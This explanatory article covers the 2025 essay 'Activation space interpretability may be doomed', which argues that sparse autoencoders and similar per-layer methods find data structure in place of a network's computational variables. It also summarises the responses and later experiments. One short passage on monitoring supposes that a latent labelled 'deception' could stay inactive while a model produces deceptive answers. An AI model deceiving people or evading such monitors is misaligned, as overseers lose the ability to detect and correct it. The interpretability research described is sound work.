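# "Activation space interpretability may be doomed" and the turn to decomposing weights

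## Sparse autoencoders and Apollo Research's work on them up to 2024

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* is an essay by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They posted it on 8 January 2025 to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where much AI safety research first appears. The essay argues that methods that take a neural network apart by looking at the numbers inside one layer at a time tend to find patterns in the data passing through that layer and miss the variables the network uses to compute.

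The essay is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internals. It mainly criticizes sparse autoencoders, which were among the field's most popular tools. Apollo had spent much of the previous year using them and trying to improve on them, so much of the essay criticized its authors' own line of work.

### Activations, weights and superposition

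A neural network turns an input into an output in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the result on. The matrices hold the network's weights, or parameters, which are set by training and then stay the same for every input. The numbers passing through the layers are the activations, which change with the input. A layer that produces 768 numbers has a 768-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in that space. GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019 that Apollo used in many of its experiments, has a residual stream of 768 numbers, a running vector that each part of the model reads from and adds to.

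The obvious way to interpret an activation space is to look at one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. Sometimes this works. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them.

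Superposition is the leading explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can give each concept its own direction. The overlaps between directions add only a little noise as long as few concepts are active at once. Any one neuron then takes part in many directions, so it responds to a mix of concepts.

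### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo this overlap. It takes the activation vector $a$ of one layer, converts it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form a dictionary. Each entry of $f$, called a latent, tells how much of its direction goes into the rebuilt vector $\hat a$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

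$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large latents, which drives most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. The autoencoder could lower the second term without making the latents any sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every dictionary direction to compensate. To prevent this, some versions fix the directions at length one, and others multiply each latent by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists later variants, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

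When training works well, only a few latents are active on any given word, and a person can look at the texts that activate a latent and guess what it represents. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. However, the loss uses only the activations $a$ from the network under study, so two networks with the same activations at this layer would get the same dictionary even if they then used those activations in entirely different ways.

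Related methods differ mainly in how much of the network they use. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Like a standard sparse autoencoder, it uses only one layer's activations, but it cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it uses information about what that layer does. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers, so it also uses information about how activations at different depths are related. An end-to-end sparse autoencoder sits at one layer, but its training signal comes from the model's final output and so passes through all the later layers.

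### Two attempts to look for computation

The end-to-end version came from Apollo. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) warned eight months before the January essay that sparse autoencoders may learn "more about the structure of the dataset" than about how the network computes. Training on squared error pushes a dictionary to capture whatever makes the activations vary, whether or not a later layer uses it. Larger dictionaries make this worse, because a latent for one broad category tends to split into several narrower ones. In the limit, a dictionary could hold one entry per data point, which would reconstruct every activation without explaining anything about the network.

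To fix this, they stopped training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately. Instead, they inserted its output into the frozen model, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's new predictions and its original ones. They kept the sparsity penalty. For layer 6 of GPT2-small, they compared three autoencoders that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. This loss measures, in nats, how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

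| Training target | Latents active per token | Latents in use overall | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to achieve the same result. Braun and colleagues concluded that it must be using latents for things that matter little to the model's predictions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, which is tolerable. A bigger problem was that the end-to-end autoencoder matched the final output but pushed the activations in between far from their usual values, so it might have reached the same output by a different route through the network. The version in the third row of the table adds a loss term that keeps the later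 layers close to their original activations. This fixed the problem, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term can again reward features that do little for the output.

In the same month, in *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to identify a network's computation without sparse autoencoders. Jake Mendel, also then at Apollo, was a co-author. The method starts with PCA in each layer, discards directions along which the activations hardly vary, and rescales the rest to equal variance. Then it works backwards from the last layer. At each layer it calculates the Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how strongly each direction in that layer affects each feature in the next, and rotates the layer's axes to line up with the main directions of influence. This removes directions that vary a lot but have no effect on later layers.

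The method helped somewhat on toy models. In the middle layers of five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, PCA gave about 14 directions with no apparent role in the answer, compared with 3 for the new basis. In small image classifiers, the method isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network used it.

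The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others the researchers examined were hard to interpret. Plain PCA gave similar results. The researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the interactions between layers in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1 nats, so the extra information about derivatives had added very little. It is unclear how far this counts against using such information, because the method also assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models rely heavily on superposition, that assumption alone could explain the failure.

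### Mendel on the geometry of features

In June 2024 Mendel made another criticism of the theory behind sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder reconstructed its layer perfectly and every latent had a clear meaning, Mendel thought that someone who knew those meanings, and when each latent was active, would still not understand the activation space, because that information leaves out where each direction points. Under the superposition hypothesis, the directions are placed more or less arbitrarily, as long as they interfere little. But Engels and colleagues had found that language models place the days of the week around a circle, in order, and maps of dictionary directions generally show related features close together.

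Mendel did not offer a replacement theory, but considered that each such pattern might need its own explanation, that superposition might need a supplement, or that a better theory might replace it and also explain the success of sparse autoencoders. In any sensible map of meaning, sentences about blue boats lie near other sentences about boats and near other sentences about blue things, and a method that looks for clusters will find those clusters regardless of how the network uses the map. Mendel added in a footnote that a dataset contains much more structure than a model uses, and that a powerful enough method can easily find structure that the model cannot use. "Activation space interpretability may be doomed" made nearly the same argument in January 2025.

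### How much of the model survives reconstruction

Bushnaq had a plainer complaint in 2024, about how badly sparse autoencoders reconstructed anything. The usual test is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and see how much worse the model predicts text. Papers often report the result as the share of loss recovered, a score that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses:

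$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\text{recon}}$ the loss with the autoencoder in place, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the whole layer. Zeroing a layer wrecks a language model, so the denominator is huge and high scores are easy to get. For example, if a model's loss is 2 nats untouched, 3 with the autoencoder and 13 with zeros, the autoencoder scores 91%, even though a 1-nat increase is an enormous loss of ability. Lowering the loss by another tenth of a nat takes more training compute the better a model already is.

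Bushnaq therefore preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch that performed only as well as the original model with the autoencoder inserted. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, Bushnaq estimated that for the best autoencoders of the day this was usually less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original model's training compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. These estimates were rough. Other researchers in the discussion agreed with the point but noted that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. Even a perfect score would not prove much, because a layer's raw neurons reconstruct it without any error.

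Those numbers describe the autoencoders of 2024, and newer measurements look less severe. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting an autoencoder raises the loss of nine open models by amounts ranging from 0.08 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia increase can be roughly converted into compute, because the developers trained all sizes of Pythia on the same amount of text. Pythia-6.9B with its autoencoder has a loss of 3.20 nats, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, which took about a fifth of the compute to train. Gemma-2-9B with its autoencoder still clearly outperforms the intact Gemma-2-2B. Part of the damage comes from errors in the first principal component. Restoring that component separately reduced the loss increase by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 11% or less for the other eight models.

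Bushnaq's measure is now called "pretraining compute recovered". It is the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when its loss equaled the reconstruction's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this measure but notes that few papers report it, so nobody can say precisely how much sparse autoencoders have improved on it.

### Circuits in superposition

Apollo's last work before the essay was about computation. Earlier theory had shown how a network can store many concepts in few dimensions and compute many simple logical functions on them. In *Circuits in Superposition*, posted on 14 October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel extended this to whole networks. They asked how large a single network must be to do the work of $T$ small networks with $n$ weights each, if any one input needs only $k$ of the $T$.

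Their construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. There are too many subspaces to fit without overlap, so a small network that should be idle picks up faint signals from the active ones. The small networks also share neurons. The construction copies each small neuron onto several large ones and averages them to recover its value, so errors in a few copies have little effect. Keeping the total noise below what the small networks can tolerate requires about $kTn$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with the large network's number of weights, which is far greater than its number of neurons.

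Some of the mathematics was wrong. The noise builds up from layer to layer, and in the original design it eventually swamps the signal. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs this with a more careful allocation, in which any two circuits share at most one large neuron for each small one, and with the requirement that idle circuits ignore small disturbances. For circuits $d$ neurons wide in a network $D$ neurons wide, with $z$ circuits active at a time, the limit is roughly

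$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

again up to logarithmic factors. With $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $z = 10$ that comes to some 10,000 circuits, where giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 1,000. Mere storage is far cheaper: the number of features a layer can hold without computing on them grows exponentially with $D$. Practice has been less generous than the formula. In the discussion under *Rotations in Superposition*, a later test with hand-set weights, one participant reported that the scheme worked for $T(d/D)^2$ below 0.004. At that threshold the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before superposition gains anything at all.

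The correction did not change the main conclusions, two of which bear directly on the January essay. The first is that the large network's weights in this construction are a sum of separate vectors, one for each small network, and there can be no more of these vectors than there are weights. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that a suitable procedure might recover the small networks directly from the weights, and Apollo was already trying to build one. The second conclusion is that a small network's steps need not line up with the large network's layers, and its internal variables need not be sparse or lie along single directions. One layer's activations may therefore consist largely of unfinished calculations, and a dictionary fitted to them could not separate these from the results that later layers use.

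## The argument of January 2025 in four examples

Chughtai and Bushnaq criticized methods that decompose each layer's activations without information about what the rest of the network does with them. They called this approach activation space interpretability. It includes sparse autoencoders, PCA and reading individual neurons. Transcoders, end-to-end autoencoders and methods that combine activations with gradients fall outside it because they use more of the network. Still, Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that any public technique, in its standard form, could handle all of their examples. They claimed that activation space interpretability would probably find features of the activations, when researchers want features of the model.

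### Two kinds of feature

Features of the activations are directions that explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations. The essay suggests making this precise by looking for the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. If you were sending a colleague one layer's activations for a million inputs, a good dictionary of directions would shorten the message, because for each input you would only need to name a few entries and give their values.

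Features of the model are the variables that the network's computations use. The essay proposes making this precise by drawing the whole network as a causal graph. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the earlier one helps compute the later one. The best decomposition gives the simplest graph, with few edges and separate clusters for circuits that do different things.

Finding the shortest description requires only a list of activation vectors from one layer, while finding the simplest graph also requires knowing how the layers interact. The same decomposition could be best on both measures, but nothing guarantees it, and the essay gives four examples where the best decompositions would differ. These are thought experiments, and Chughtai and Bushnaq did not compute either measure for a real network.

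### A curve that the network ignores

Suppose a network adds two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and every input in the data happens to lie on a spiral. The distance along the spiral then determines both $x$ and $y$. If the first layer only rotates its input, the activations lie on a rotated spiral, and the distance along it describes each activation with one number instead of two. That makes the distance an excellent feature of the activations, but the network never uses it. The network adds $x$ and $y$ directly, and would add them just as well for a point off the spiral.

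Mendel noted in 2024 that real data contain far more structure than a network uses. Because activations are transformed inputs, they will still contain much of this unused structure. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully understanding a network's activations can be harder than fully understanding the network. They also point out that the features a network uses should not depend on the dataset used to study it, but they found that the latents of a sparse autoencoder depend heavily on its training data.

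### Two dictionaries for one curve

In the second example, the activations follow a curve through ten dimensions, which the network does use but divides differently from a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder with 500 latents covers the curve with 500 short segments, only a few of which are active at a time. The network approximates the same curve with 100 directions of its own, spaced more coarsely than the autoencoder's segments along most of the curve and much more finely on a few stretches where small differences matter to later layers. Most of the 500 latents would match none of the 100 directions, and a researcher who looks only at this layer cannot know which stretches matter. The researcher may not even notice that there is a curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that autoencoders find such a set of latents at the input to GPT2-small's first layer, where the curve encodes a token's position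 in the text.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, used points on a circle to test how autoencoders divide up a curve. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, and adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. Rebuilding a point midway between two neighbouring directions requires both latents. If the directions are evenly spaced and have length one, and the point is at distance one from the centre, the two latents' activations must add up to 1.41 with four directions but only 1.01 with 24. The data did not come from a network, so the arcs could not reflect how any network used the circle.

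But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not tile the shape, and adding latents soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues do not know which kind of shape is typical of real networks.

Where slicing does keep lowering the loss, it can also crowd out other features. Michaud and colleagues modelled an autoencoder as dividing $N$ latents among features, the $i$-th most common of which occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Giving $n$ latents to a curved feature leaves an error proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If every feature is curved and $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows only as

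$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

so features found per latent fall towards zero as the dictionary grows. A single curved feature can be enough to cause trouble. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

### Colour and shape

The third example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so these are the model's features. An autoencoder with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, in which case two latents would be active for each object (an L0 of 2). It could also learn one latent for each kind of object, and then only one would be active (an L0 of 1). Training rewards sparsity, so the autoencoder learns the four combinations, which the essay calls composed features. Anthropic's *Distributed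 Representations* also uses coloured shapes, borrowed from Thorpe (1989), to distinguish composition from superposition, and notes that the two differ in how they generalise and in what a network can compute from them linearly.

Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty would probably not help, because the composed latents are sparser and also give a shorter description. Specifying which one of the four composed latents is active takes 2 bits, while specifying which two of the four separate features are active takes about 2.6, since there are six possible pairs. A code designed for objects with exactly one colour and one shape would need only 2 bits for the separate features too, but a researcher would have to know about the two-by-two structure in advance to design it. In a real layer, there would be an unknown number of other features, and even a researcher who spotted the structure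 could not tell from the activations whether later layers used colour and shape separately.

Researchers had worried about composed features before. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built small synthetic datasets to test whether autoencoders learn common combinations of features instead of the true features. In the discussion that followed, one of them conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones they had intended, so the autoencoder had not really learned compositions. Even when researchers design the data themselves, it can be hard to say what the true features are.

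Sparsity does not always favour combinations. In the comments under the January essay, one of its authors gave a counterexample with two groups of nine features each. If $k$ features in each group are active at a time, a dictionary with one entry per feature has $2k$ of its 18 entries active. A dictionary with one entry for each pair of features, one from each group, has $9 \times 9 = 81$ entries. An entry is active when both features in its pair are, so $k^2$ entries are active, which is more than $2k$ when $k$ is greater than 2.

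| Active features in each group | L0 with pairs | L0 with separate features | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Pairs |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Separate features |

With three active features in each group, the author expected a well-tuned autoencoder to learn the separate features. But sparsity would still determine whether it learned the separate features or the pairs, and later layers might use the pairs even when three features are active, or the separate features when only one is.

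The result also depends on how the autoencoder measures sparsity. The table shows the number of active latents, but the loss function in the previous section penalises their total size. Suppose the features and dictionary directions all have length one, and the features are perpendicular to each other. The latents for the separate features then have a total size of $2k$. Each of the $k^2$ pairs needs a latent of size $\sqrt{2}/k$, for a total of $\sqrt{2}\,k$. The pairs therefore have the smaller total for every $k$, so the counterexample works only for autoencoders that limit the number of active latents.

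A network might also use both kinds of feature at once. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, describes a hypothetical language model with directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The same space has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular mix of them. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others read the size direction, which also serves for houses and economies. The activation vector $a$ can be written in two ways:

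$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Here $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the animal and attribute directions, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ measure how strongly each is present. Each sum equals the whole vector, so a dictionary that used both sets with these coefficients would give $2a$. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but the coefficients then no longer equal the values that the circuits read. If the dictionary contains only the animals, a circuit that reads size has small connections to all 1,000 of them, and if it contains only the attributes, a circuit that reads "elephant" has connections to all 50.

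A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this model, because it cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq accepted that it cannot, but replied that the circuits that look up animal facts would still be very hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes. Bushnaq guesses that language models often work this way, since their many circuits have little reason to share one dictionary.

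### Computing a square

The fourth example comes in two versions. In the simpler one, a layer of ten neurons receives a number $x$ and outputs an approximation of $x^2$. Each neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ with its own $a$ and $b$, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten results. That sum depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the other nine dimensions are by-products of approximating a curve with straight segments.

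Three neurons are enough to show the problem. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

equals $x^2$ exactly at $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$:

| $x$ | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The direction that matters is (1, 2, 2), the weights in the sum. PCA on the four activation vectors gives a first component of about (1, 0.74, 0.33). It accounts for 95% of the variance but is about 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2), and the other two components are more than 50 degrees away. A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct all four vectors perfectly with three latents, one for each non-zero row. The row closest to (1, 2, 2) is (3, 2, 1), which is 37 degrees away.

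The activations do not contain the answer, so no analysis of them alone could solve this. With output weights of (1, 1, 1), the same activations would produce 0, 1, 3 and 6, the triangular numbers.

Chughtai and Bushnaq said the ten-neuron version would be easy to test, and commenters tried it. One reported that two principal components dominated the activations and attributed this to the input weights. Without the offsets $b$, every positive $x$ gives a multiple of one fixed vector and every negative $x$ gives a multiple of another. These components therefore reflect how $x$ enters the layer and don't show how the next layer uses the result.

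The same commenter found the right direction by applying PCA to gradients instead of activations. In the three-neuron case, the derivative of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) for every input, and the gradient of any loss calculated from the output is a multiple of that. The reply from the essay's side was that this supports the essay's argument, because gradients contain information about later computations that the activations lack. The right analysis of gradients might in principle recover a model's features in general, but this may be difficult in practice. A participant who had worked on Apollo's weight-decomposition project said that training for sparsity with gradient-based estimates of each part's effect had been very brittle.

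### Many circuits in one layer

A researcher could solve the ten-neuron version by reading the output weights, since they contain only one direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq anticipated this objection, and their second version packs many such circuits into one layer in superposition. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Without sharing, the circuits would need 800,000 neurons, so each neuron is part of 20 circuits on average.

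The circuits' ten-dimensional subspaces overlap, and later layers perhaps use only one direction in each. The output weights no longer show which direction that is, because 80,000 results share 10,000 dimensions and each row of the output matrix mixes many functions. An autoencoder or PCA would almost certainly split the subspaces into directions other than the ones later layers use.

The resulting latents could still look interpretable. They would tend to lie near the subspaces of particular circuits, so the texts that activate a latent most strongly would often have something in common. In the three-neuron example, a researcher could correctly label the autoencoder's latents "$x$ is 1", "$x$ is 2" and "$x$ is 3". Together, the labels would describe a lookup table, but the layer computes a single weighted sum. In the large layer, the researcher would notice the problem only when tracing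 the latents' effects on the next layer and finding that many of them had to combine in complicated ways to produce one result.

Chughtai and Bushnaq note that a circuit that evaluates a logical statement as true or false would illustrate the point as well as squaring does, because many operations need several neurons in combination and so leave unused structure in the activations. How common such by-products are in real models depends on how much those models compute in superposition, which Chughtai and Bushnaq assume and do not measure.

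### Consequences and remedies

Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a layer's activations contain some structure that plays no part in the network's computations, and that some of the structure of those computations does not appear in any single layer's activations. A researcher who decomposes each layer and then looks for connections between the latents may therefore find tangled connections, even if the network is well organised.

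This also matters for monitoring, which aims to track one aspect of a model without understanding the whole. A developer might use a latent labelled "deception" as an alarm, but if the latent has no clean causal link to the computation that produces deceptive answers, it could stay inactive while that computation runs, or activate when it isn't running.

The essay proposes three ways to give decomposition methods the information they lack. Researchers could start from better assumptions about how networks organise their computations, although they usually plan to learn this by first decomposing activations well. They could look for the decomposition that makes the whole network simplest, using activations or gradients from several layers at once and, for example, penalising connections between features in different layers. Or they could decompose the weights directly into circuits, as *Interpretability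 in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) did for toy models the same month.

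## Objections, answers and later tests, 2025 to 2026

Most of the commenters who disagreed with the essay accepted its examples but disputed its conclusion. One said the criticisms were good but did not justify the title, because a layer's activations contain everything the network needs for its prediction and so remain a sensible place to start. Another doubted that the essay contained a conclusive argument. One author agreed that it did not, and said this was why the title used "may be doomed" rather than "is doomed".

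The second commenter described a range of views. On the most optimistic, researchers could find nearly all of a model's features by making a few sensible assumptions, such as sparsity, and would need to look at later layers only in odd cases. On a middle view, a layer has many plausible decompositions that contradict each other, and researchers can tell which is right only by looking at later layers. Even then, finding any one decomposition would be progress if there were a simple way to convert it into the others. On the most pessimistic view, any decomposition of a layer in isolation is misleading. The field's usual strategy of decomposing each layer first, then merging, adjusting or discarding latents as circuits emerge, depends on the pessimistic view being wrong.

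In the essay's example of coloured shapes, the value of "red" is the sum of the latents for red squares and red circles, so the wrong dictionary is easy to convert into the right one. In its example of a layer with 80,000 overlapping circuits, there may be no simple conversion. Both are thought experiments, so they cannot show which case is typical of real networks.

### Are readable labels enough?

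One commenter argued that a researcher can still learn what a network represents from a dictionary that contains "red square" instead of "red" and "square". On this view, networks do not use human concepts anyway, so interpretability is a kind of translation, and more than one translation can be useful. A researcher can find the effect of redness on a later layer by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle".

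The reply from the essay's side was that the same defence would cover raw neurons, since they represent the activations without error and every feature of the model is a linear combination of them. On this view, the whole job of a decomposition is to find which combinations later layers use, so needing the later layers to do this concedes the essay's point. The commenter answered that knowing which concepts a network represents would be a great achievement, but doubted that sparse autoencoders capture all of them.

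The reply succeeds if the goal is to explain how a network computes. It is weaker if the goal is to translate the network's activations into terms people can read, because people can often read latents and usually can't read neurons. But a translation with one latent per combination of features needs many more latents than one with a latent per feature. Twenty colours and thirty shapes make 50 separate features but 600 combinations. An autoencoder with one latent per combination would also have none for a green hexagon if its training data contained no green hexagons, even if the network handled them correctly.

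The commenter's defence also assumes that readable labels describe something the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks that had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each autoencoder, based on texts that activated them, and used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated that latent.

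Descriptions of latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. But latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "small", at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and one in Pythia-6.9B covered economic development and growth.

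This supports the first example, about structure in the data that the network does not use. Text repeats words, a random network preserves that pattern, and the autoencoder finds it. The experiment does not show that latents from trained models are equally meaningless, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it does. It has no bearing on the other three examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 for a more practical reason. In tests such as detecting harmful requests, simple classifiers trained on raw activations did better than classifiers trained on the autoencoders' latents. Those results are evidence against the usefulness of translating activations into latents, but they do not show whether latents match the variables a network computes with.

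### What steering can show

Commenters also suggested testing latents by experiment. If a researcher changes or removes a direction and the output changes as expected, the network presumably uses that direction. One commenter added that a reliable test would help researchers find better methods by quickly showing which ones worked. Someone replied by asking how anyone would know what the output should be after the change, and how to tell a true feature from a direction close to it. Steering gives some evidence that a direction has a causal effect, but it does not identify the feature.

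In the adding network from the essay's first example, moving an activation along the spiral changes $x$ and $y$, and therefore usually the sum, so the distance along the spiral passes the test even though the network does not use it. A researcher would have to push the activation off the spiral to find the mistake.

A direction can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from a run on input A into a run on input B. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one gives

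$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both inputs, but changing it would change the output. With $a_A = (1, 0)$, $a_B = (-1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched activation is $(0, 1)$. This activates the second neuron and changes the output, although copying the whole activation, or either neuron alone, would have had no effect.

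Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT2-small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to another person, so the right next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8 to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, while patching all the neurons in the layer increased that preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers reduced the 47% cut to 14%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name. They therefore do not reject patching in general.

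Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even explanations researchers would want can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Later work also points to training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect selects such parts. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final state. Training the direction to match the effect of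 the whole state removed most of the excess. A standard sparse autoencoder should not have this bias, because its training doesn't take into account how the latents affect the output, but the problem with the spiral remains.

### Methods that use more of the network

One commenter thought that end-to-end autoencoders could largely solve the first example, and that a transcoder could find the square in the fourth. The reply was that the essay's criticism doesn't cover these methods, so their success would support its argument. A standard transcoder would probably find the square, but with difficulty, because it would have to build it from many latents.

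Another commenter doubted that transcoders and crosscoders avoid the problems. Suppose a layer only rotates data that lie on a curve, as in the first example. A crosscoder trained on the activations before and after the rotation can still divide the curve into short segments and use one latent for each segment in both places. A transcoder can also use such segments to predict their rotated versions. Neither method's training rewards ignoring the curve. Similarly, if coloured shapes appear in several layers, "red square" is the sparser choice in all of them.

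One of the essay's authors agreed that the standard versions share these problems, a point already made in a footnote to the essay, but called those versions a step in the right direction. Adding information from other layers does not help unless the training objective also rewards a dictionary for matching what the layers do. An end-to-end autoencoder has an advantage on the adding network because it only has to preserve the sum.

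### How far latents depend on the data and the training run

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported a clear case of the dependence on training data that Chughtai and Bushnaq later criticized. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large text collection, and the other using chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One latent from the chat autoencoder did this at least as well as 32 from the Pile autoencoder. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since an autoencoder trained on chat data did better even when its activations came from the base version of Qwen, before chat training.

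Their explanation was that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, and a dictionary of limited size tends to leave out rare concepts. In that case, both dictionaries could contain different selections of the model's real features, which would be less serious than the problem in the first example.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) compared the effects of the training data and the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. The autoencoders it compared all had 12,288 latents and used layer 8 of GPT2-small.

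| Difference between the two autoencoders | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|
| Synthetic children's stories or web text (TinyStories, RedPajama) | 6% |
| Two collections of web text (OpenWebText, RedPajama) | 24% |
| Two broad text collections (the Pile, RedPajama) | 29% |
| Random seed only | 55% |

The data clearly matter, but almost half of the latents had no match even when the data were the same. Larger dictionaries can overlap even less. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. So some of the disagreement between datasets probably comes from the training procedure.

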